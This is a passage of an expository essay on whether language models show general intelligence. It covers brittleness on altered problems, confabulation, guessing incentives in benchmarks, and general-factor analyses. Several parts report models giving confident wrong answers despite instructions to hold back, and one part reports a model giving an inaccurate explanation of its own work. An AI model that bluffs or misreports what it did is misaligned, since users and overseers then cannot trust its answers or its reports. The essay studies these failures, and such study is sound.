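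The models may have included the five small kiwis in the sum because school problems rarely mention a number for no reason. The researchers partly addressed this possibility by putting eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both are small models, but a person would probably have learned from the examples to ignore irrelevant clauses.

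Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models match patterns from their training data and can't reason logically. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that the models they tested did well on word problems partly because the problems had the usual form.

### Common answers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) varied how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable.

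Bayes' theorem helps to explain why:

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{message}) \times P(\text{message})$$

The last term is how probable the message was before anyone saw the cipher. If the shift is known, only one message fits, so this term should make no difference to the answer. But a system that decodes some letters unreliably can't rule out other messages, and will often choose the most ordinary one. People fill in a smudged letter the same way, which is usually sensible, but it becomes a weakness when the answer can be worked out exactly and is unusual.

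### Re-tests on reasoning models

All of these results predate *reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. McCoy and colleagues (2024) repeated their tests on an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and found large gains on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But the probability of the answer still affected its accuracy. The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable.

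In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) updated the irrelevant-clause test by adding unrelated sentences to mathematics problems. These sentences, which included the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Such a remark could hardly look like part of the problem, so the defence of the kiwi answers doesn't apply. But the researchers had used an automatic search to find sentences that caused errors, and a doubled error rate may still be low.

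*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the wolf example. It changed a phrase in the conditions of elementary problems, and the performance of leading models of the time, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, fell by as much as 60%.

EsoLang-Bench's results from March 2026 point the same way, though part of the gap between common and rare programming languages is plain difficulty.

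Reasoning models have therefore reduced brittleness without removing it. The exact figures soon go out of date, so anyone who wants to know whether a new model is brittle has to test it.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Some of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic then tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make longer at will. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) called their paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, and it started a public argument. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes this many moves:

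$$M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Five discs take 31 moves, and ten take 1,023.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less intermediate work, although they had room for more. Even giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

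Critics soon found a serious mistake in another of the puzzles, which involved ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving those cases.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that listed the model Claude Opus as an author, made this point. It also reported that, although a full list of moves for a tall tower is longer than a model can write, models could write a program to print the moves for 15 discs when asked. Lawsen later said that he wrote the reply as a joke and that it contained errors.

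The objection about length is only partly right. The models could write up to about 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so the limit explains failures at 13 discs and above. But the models were already failing at ten discs.

Small errors may explain more of the collapse, because a single wrong move spoils the solution. If a model makes each move correctly with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of completing the puzzle is:

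$$P(\text{solved}) = q^{\,2^n - 1}$$

If the chance of getting each move right is 99.9%, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without an error is 97% with five discs but only 36% with ten. A low, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) ran both puzzles again. They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered, but the models still had trouble at around eight discs. When the researchers used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, the models easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs.

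The reported collapse on large river puzzles therefore didn't hold up, but some of the trouble with the Tower of Hanoi did. The observed drop in intermediate work also holds up, though its cause is unclear. None of this is strong evidence of brittleness, since extra discs make the task longer and few people could write down 1,023 moves without a mistake.

In another, more relevant result from Apple, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within a few moves on a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that river-crossing puzzles like this were rare in its training data.

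Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The researchers had divided up the task and supplied the strategy, so the result shows that people can build a very reliable system from a less reliable model, but not that the model could have organised the work itself.

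### Do repaired failures show generality or patching?

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a list of prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. In one, GPT-2 added another trophy to two trophies and got five. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of these prompts on the latest version of GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reports five to seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they are graded. Alexander also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and gave the newer version four and a half points. He describes a cycle in which a critic claims that some trivial task a model fails requires true intelligence, a bigger model then does the task, and the critic finds another.

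In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he thought they still had no model of the world, and that anyone who tried could still easily make them fail. He also said developers might have added published examples to the training data.

His collaborator Ernest Davis noticed a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had tried only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he couldn't find any answers that had got worse. The same flaw can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It will fail about 40, and if it is asked those 40 again, it will get about 24 right. When Davis tried a full set of their questions on the newer GPT-3, he found a smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

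A tester can tell patching from growing generality by comparing a model's results on the published prompts with its results on new prompts of the same kind. A patched model should do better on the published prompts, while a more general one should do about equally well on both. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each prompt and found no sign of patching. In 2023, one of his readers gave all 15 prompts to GPT-4 and judged every answer correct. The reader also reworded a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well. This evidence is informal, but it favours general improvement over patching.

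Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find many failures of reasoning. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* that he declined because he expected them to succeed. The two men disagreed about what the failures meant. Alexander thought the failures gave no reason to believe that larger models would stop improving before reaching human level. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had misrepresented him as saying the failures *proved* that purely statistical AI was a dead end.

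As with viral failures, it matters how much searching it takes to find a brittle failure. Marcus himself expected to find fewer glaring errors per attempt in GPT-4, and thought that making it fail might take three paragraphs instead of one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the critics in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* He separated the question of whether people think the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether larger models would lead to better AI. On the first question, looking for new failures is a legitimate experiment, so critics who do it aren't moving the goalposts. On the second, a machine can match or exceed a natural ability while working differently, as an aeroplane does, so a failure no person would make may show that a model isn't humanlike without showing that it isn't intelligent.

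Pinker also doubted that "general intelligence" means anything, because every intelligence is a set of particular mechanisms that serve particular goals. Aaronson replied that a machine that thought like Einstein, only a thousand times faster, would clearly deserve to be called superintelligent, even if nobody could define the word. He expected the engineering question to become much clearer by 2030, and suggested watching for models that could reject absurd premises or produce original proofs. Models have since solved some open Erdős problems.

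Later models have shown that Alexander was right that none of the failures on Marcus's lists marked a permanent limit. This record should make people slower to assume that the next model will repeat today's failures. But a failure is still evidence about whether the model that made it has general intelligence, regardless of what its successor can do.

### People are brittle too

Scott Alexander also points out on Astral Codex Ten that people make similar mistakes. He asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had put to GPT-3, and she got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. This was an informal test of one child, but nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she lacked something all adults have.

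Alexander also cites the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. He may have been unwilling, rather than unable, to reason from a stranger's word. When a model gives an unexpected answer, it is similarly unclear whether it lacks the ability to reason through the question.

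Schoolchildren also have trouble with irrelevant numbers. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. 76 pupils calculated an age from the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect a pupil with real mathematical understanding to perform differently when only the names in a problem change, as models do, but they didn't test any pupils.

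Linguists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do in principle, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly still knows how to add. Wu and colleagues suggest that people have the competence to handle altered rules but may need time to show it. However, they did not test any people, and models may also have competence that a quick test does not reveal.

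A fair comparison would give people and models the same task, instructions and practice. Lampinen (2023) found that an earlier comparison of how people and models handle deeply nested sentences had given the people training first but the models none. When he gave the models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models the same letter puzzles, such as working out what "ijkl" becomes if "abcd" becomes "abce". When they changed the order of the alphabet, people still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it could write and run code. If they are right, the model understood the analogy but failed at the counting. That is still a weakness,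 because people solved the altered puzzles without running code.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that people and models share at least one form of brittleness. Both are more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, whether or not it follows from the premises.

Irrelevant changes sometimes make people fail too, so such a failure doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. But models can be much more brittle than people. Lewis and Mitchell's altered alphabets greatly affected the models' performance and hardly affected people's.

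### How much brittleness should count

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no system is general in an absolute sense. A claim of generality has to specify a range of tasks and how often each one comes up, and he proves that an arbitrarily small change in that mix can make the claim false. This can happen even when performance barely drops. Suppose a system needs an average of 90% to count as general and scores exactly that. If one task in a hundred is replaced by one it always fails, its average falls to 89.1% and it no longer counts as general. Majumdar also thinks that human competence depends on the mix of tasks. It is therefore more useful to ask how much performance a system loses, and on how many kinds of task, than whether it ever loses any.

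Brittleness is relevant mainly to the argument's third premise, because a model would be expected to solve familiar puzzles whether it had general intelligence or a large collection of narrow mechanisms, but the expected results on altered puzzles are different. The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts from a 10% probability that the model has general intelligence.

| Observation | Probability with general intelligence | Probability with narrow mechanisms | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
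|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Solves the familiar puzzle | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Solves the altered puzzle | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.8 | 24% |
| Fails the altered puzzle | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 2% |

With these numbers, one altered puzzle is much more informative than one familiar puzzle, whether or not the system solves it. A second altered puzzle of the same kind would add less.

Brittleness most weakens the evidence from fluency on familiar subjects, where the model could have relied largely on recall. It does little to weaken the evidence from a program that passes thorough tests or a proof that experts have checked, because those results are correct however the model reached them. A brittle model may also have general intelligence at a lower level, since even the models of 2023 beat guessing on most altered tasks. The claim that a model is "near the human level" is harder to defend when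 it fails after changes that people handle easily with the same instructions and time.

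## Confabulation: fluent statements that are false

A model can also fail on an unaltered question by giving a false answer that reads just like a true one. This is confabulation, which most people in the field call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

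Confabulation differs from lying, because a liar says something they believe is false in order to deceive. It also differs from an open guess. Someone who says "June, I think, but I'm not sure" tells the listener how far to trust the date, whereas a bare "15-06" looks the same as a date copied from a birth certificate. Confabulation differs from an ordinary error too, because an ordinary error usually has a cause that one can find, such as a slip in a long sum or a misprint in a reference book.

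Confabulation isn't sharply distinct from ordinary error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned two or three in each of ten trials. Kalai and colleagues also call this a hallucination, although it probably happens because models process tokens instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, one.

Confabulation weakens the first premise of the argument from fluency, because it makes good writing very weak evidence that an answer is true. Suppose 99% of a model's true answers and 98% of its false answers are fluent. The likelihood ratio is then 1.01, so a reader who gave an answer a 70% chance of being true should raise that to about 70.2% after seeing that it is fluent. Fluent answers on twenty subjects therefore don't show how many of those subjects the model knows.

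### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on enough English can form the plural of a word it has never seen, because plurals follow a pattern. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. A model is seldom wrong about Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts, but it is more likely to be wrong about one that appears only once, such as in an obituary.

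If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a network fresh from the first stage of training to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. Their reasoning builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, facts that appear once in the training data indicate how many questions will be about facts that don't appear at all. The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

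$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the network's responses that are false, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of examples, and m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms subtract about one percentage point, which leaves 19% minus δ. With only a million examples they subtract about 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker.

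The last term, δ, measures poor *calibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. δ is a simpler check, made at only one level of probability. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because a network that was systematically too sure or too unsure could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. A network that predicts text well will therefore produce some false statements, even if its training data contain none. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a version of this that didn't include questions from a user or the option of answering "I don't know".

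The 2025 paper also has a more general result, which connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The network can take this test if the researchers treat every statement above a certain probability as one it accepts. When there are far more possible falsehoods than truths and δ is small, the result is roughly:

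$$\text{err} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{test}}$$

A network that misclassifies 10% of the statements will therefore produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. If it can't separate truths from falsehoods, it must give some probability to the falsehoods, so it sometimes writes them. On this account, confabulation has the same causes as any other misclassification, including missing information, a model unsuited to the task, and errors in the data.

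These results don't make confabulation inevitable in a finished product. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers would never confabulate if it replied "I don't know" to every other question. It would be useless at predicting text, but developers don't have to optimise for that after the first stage of training.

### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward it for guessing. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score from answering is:

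$$E = p - (1-p)\,k$$

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores zero. If the chance of being correct is p, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Without a penalty, k is zero, so answering has the higher expected score however small p is.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
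|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" scores zero in every column, so a model should abstain wherever the expected score for answering is negative. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They propose adding a threshold like this to existing benchmarks and stating it in each question, so that a model can use it to determine when to guess.

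Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four well-known benchmarks, including the GSM8K word problems, and explains how the scoring can affect a model directly. When developers use GSM8K for reinforcement learning, a response without the right number earns no reward, so admitting ignorance does no better than a wrong guess. A benchmark that developers use only for testing affects models less directly, by making a model that guesses look better than one that abstains.

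Further training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which compare the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The model therefore had useful information about its own uncertainty before reinforcement learning, at least for four-option questions.

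### Rates in current models

Some tests do reward restraint. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe one from their company, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. Its short factual questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and are meant to be so hard that only an expert in the field would know the answer. One question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is when the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

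The model has no web search, and its instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

$$H = \frac{w}{w + q + a}$$

w is the number of wrong answers, q the number that are partly right and a the number of questions the model declined. Right answers don't appear in the formula, so H is the share of questions the model answered wrongly *among those it failed to get right*. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

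Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy, and says the new version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The table draws on its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some of the figures were calculated from the published scores, including every wrong-answer figure, Claude Opus 5.5's right-answer figure and Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate.

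| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Likelihood ratio of an answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 1.5 |

The last column is one divided by the hallucination rate. It measures how strongly a model's decision to give a definite answer supports that answer being right, leaving aside partly right ones. When Argon answers, the chance that it is right rises from 48% to about 96%, while for Fable 5.1 the chance rises only from 68% to about 76%. Fable 5.1 has the most right answers and also the most wrong ones. All four models write fluently, so a reader can't tell from a single reply whether it came from a model like Argon or one like Fable 5.1.

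GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both had a hallucination rate of 50%, but rates across models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run from 4% to 69%. These differences count against blaming benchmarks for everything. The three companies compete on many of the same right-or-wrong tests, so their own choices in training must matter a great deal. Blaming everyone's benchmarks is also convenient for a developer, and three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI.

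Models have improved a lot on this test. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%. Carbon now has a net score of 54 on a harder set of questions. But progress has been uneven. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, Grok 4.20 gave a wrong answer about one time in five when it didn't know the right one, a record low. The next month GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, more than any model before it, but had a hallucination rate of 86%.

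But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every hard question. On the leaderboard for the earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Why tests disagree

The same answers can give very different error rates, depending on which questions are counted. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and declined or half-answered the other six. Its wrong answers were therefore 37% of all questions, 39% of its definite answers and 86% of the questions it didn't get right. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* described the last figure as the model lying in 86 cases out of 100 when it doesn't know. The article applied the figure to the right group of questions, but the test only counts wrong answers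 and can't detect the intention to deceive that "lying" implies.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model generated two follow-up questions for each, so that early mistakes could lead to later ones. The tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the sources to check whether they supported it.

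Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, did best, but still hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On the research questions, search cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate of claims that the cited source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who only checks that a source exists would miss most of the remaining errors. Newer models may do better, but HalluHard would probably still give higher rates than a test of short answers, because a long reply contains more claims that could be false.

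BullshitBench consists of questions that have no answer, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention over the next two quarters. A good reply points out that the question makes no sense. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of the questions, and that GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more reasoning before it answers, pushed back on only about 35%. Peter Gostev, who reported the results, thinks that reasoning models often spend the extra time justifying the nonsense.

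Comparisons between models should therefore use results from the same version of the same test. These rates also aren't estimates for everyday conversation, because the testers chose questions that models often get wrong.

### Knowing the definition and using it

A fluent explanation can be misleading even when it is entirely true. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand an idea in only a few regular ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A language model might misunderstand an idea in a way that no person does, and pass the same questions without being able to use the idea. The researchers call this potemkin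 understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were judged correct 94.2% of the time. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time, both at writing an example to order and at editing one. They also wrongly answered a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because it uses a scale on which guessing scores 100%.

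In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

To see how common such conflicts were, the researchers had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked the same models in a separate query which was which. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent, contradicting itself only about 2% of the time, but it failed to apply its definitions correctly about as often as the other models.

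The study's weak point is that no people took the test. The researchers looked at examples of the failures and judged that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make them. But plenty of students can recite the definition of a dominant strategy and then fail to find one in a table of payoffs. A memorised definition is poor evidence of understanding in a person too, and models have had far more opportunity to memorise. Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also requiring several correct uses before they credited a model with a concept. Models that met this stricter requirement gave only modestly better answers afterwards. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are probably out of date. An observer can still use the method by following every good definition with a request to apply it to a new case.

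A model's explanation of its own work can also fail to match the results, as in experiments by Chacón Sartori. In one, the model explained that it was speeding up a program by reducing cache misses, which are delays that occur when data isn't in the processor's fast memory. The program did become about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly moved from 22.2%, so the explanation was probably wrong. In another, the model correctly identified why a neural network's training had become unstable and applied a sensible remedy, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

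### People confabulate too

People also make things up without knowing it. Chacón Sartori cites research on patients with certain brain injuries, who explain their own behaviour sincerely, fluently and wrongly. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that healthy people, too, explained why they preferred one item to another with plausible reasons that had not guided their choice. A witness can be certain she saw something that she only read about later in a newspaper. We don't conclude from such errors that people lack general intelligence, so confabulation alone doesn't show that a model lacks it.

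The usual reply is that people, especially experts, can often say where their knowledge ends. If asked when Paul Redding introduced his phrase, most people would immediately say they didn't know. Kalai and colleagues think people learn this mainly outside school, because making up a birthday there soon leads to embarrassment. In exams, students give confident guesses much as models do. Some exams, such as India's JEE, deduct marks for wrong answers. Candidates are told this in advance, so they have a reason to leave a question blank.

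This reply was strong for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When they didn't have the right answer, they gave a wrong one more than 80% of the time, despite instructions to hold back. The reply is much weaker for Gemini 4 Argon, which declined or half-answered about half the questions and got only 2% wrong. Models can therefore admit ignorance, although several of the most knowledgeable ones do it badly.

How models compare with experts is harder to establish. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard ranks only models, so it can't show how often a lawyer would answer the legal questions wrongly instead of declining. The GPT-4 charts have no human counterpart either. A fair comparison would give experts the questions from their own field, with the same instructions and no reference books. It should include questions whose answers they half remember, since that is when people are tempted to bluff.

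Human false memories also tend to be more stable than DeepSeek-V3's answers were. A person who misremembers a friend's birthday will probably give the same wrong date next week, while the model gave three different dates in three attempts. Researchers have used such inconsistencies to detect confabulation, and a user can do the same by repeating a question in several new conversations. If the answers differ, at most one can be right, but even matching answers may be false, because a model can repeat an error from its training data every time.

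## Whether abilities go together in language models as they do in people

The argument from fluency assumes that abilities that go together in people also go together in language models. Several researchers have tested this assumption by analysing tables of benchmark scores.

### Why one ability can predict another

Charles Spearman found that when people take a battery of mental tests, their scores on every test correlate positively with their scores on every other. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means neither score helps predict the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the average correlation between two mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

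The best simple prediction of someone's score on test B from their score on test A is:

$$\hat z_B = r \, z_A$$

Here r is the correlation, z_A is how far above the group's average the person scored on test A, in standard deviations, and ẑ_B is how far above average the person is predicted to score on test B. The table applies the formula to someone who scored two standard deviations above average on test A, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

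| Correlation | Predicted score on test B | Chance of being above average on test B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 0.73 | 1.46 | 98% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a very good vocabulary is therefore a decent reason to expect above-average spatial reasoning.

But the prediction is only about a person's position within the group. Researchers have also found a general factor in dogs, and even the most intelligent dogs can't read. Similarly, a high correlation among language models would let us predict that a model that excels at conversation will beat other models at another task, but it wouldn't show that any of them is close to a human adult at that task.

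### How to compute a general factor

Researchers often summarise a positive manifold with a *first principal component*. They first rescale every test so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Then they look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies as much as possible from one person, or one model, to the next:

$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j z_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j^2 = 1$$

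K is the number of tests, z_j is the rescaled score on test j, and w_j is its weight. Without the second condition, bigger weights alone could increase the variance. Dividing the variance of G by K gives the share of the battery's total variance that the component explains.

If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share is:

$$\text{share} = r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 55% for ten tests and about 63% for four. Shares from batteries of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. Even four unrelated tests would have a share of 25%.

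### A general factor across 591 models

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their 12 tests covered common sense, school mathematics, law and ethics, health, history and reading. Scores on all the tests correlated positively with one another, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The 65.6% comes from a statistical model that also includes a separate factor for knowledge and reading. A first principal component would explain about 75%.

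The correlation is higher among models partly because their scores contain less random error. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and longer tests are more reliable. Ilić and Gignac think the reliability of human tests is probably 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, while the median for the tests of models in their study was 0.97. Correcting for random error raises the human correlations to roughly 0.56 to 0.67 and the models' average to about 0.75, so this error explains a good part of the gap.

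The battery was also narrow. It had no tests of spatial reasoning, short-term memory, speed or programming, so this general factor isn't evidence that a model that codes well has other abilities. The 591 models were less independent than 591 people would be, because many public models are adapted from a few others and the researchers identified duplicates partly by comparing names.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general *ability*" because they weren't sure it was intelligence. It might be achievement, meaning skill that comes from preparation. They give the example of Watson, a system IBM built to answer questions like those on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where it beat two champions in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that Watson would probably do badly on reasoning tasks, and he proposed giving such systems new intelligence tests that their makers couldn't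 prepare for. The 12 benchmarks in Ilić and Gignac's study were public, and language models train on enormous amounts of text about the subjects those benchmarks cover. High scores could therefore reflect achievement, but the study can't distinguish achievement from intelligence.

### How progress can create a correlation

Two skills can correlate even if neither depends on the other. Suppose eight models take a coding test and a medical test.

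| Model | Year | Coding | Medicine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 2023 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 2023 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 2025 | 60 | 60 |
| F | 2025 | 60 | 80 |
| G | 2025 | 80 | 60 |
| H | 2025 | 80 | 80 |

The correlation between coding and medical skill is 0 among the 2023 models and also among the 2025 models. But across all eight models it is 0.8, and the first principal component explains 90% of the variance, because developers improved both skills between 2023 and 2025.

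Someone who sees one of these models write good code can correctly infer that it is probably good at medicine too, but only because good code is a sign that the model is recent. If they already know its release date, the code is no further evidence of its ability in medicine. People who try the latest chatbot usually know that it is recent.

### The rise and fall of a general factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute studied how the general factor changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, because no one ran the old models on the new tests and developers stopped reporting scores on the old tests.

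Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first component explained 90% of the variance, the same as in the invented example.

To find out how much of this came from general progress, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, and the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. Progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but far from all of it. Models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark also tended to be unusually good on the others.

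He also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

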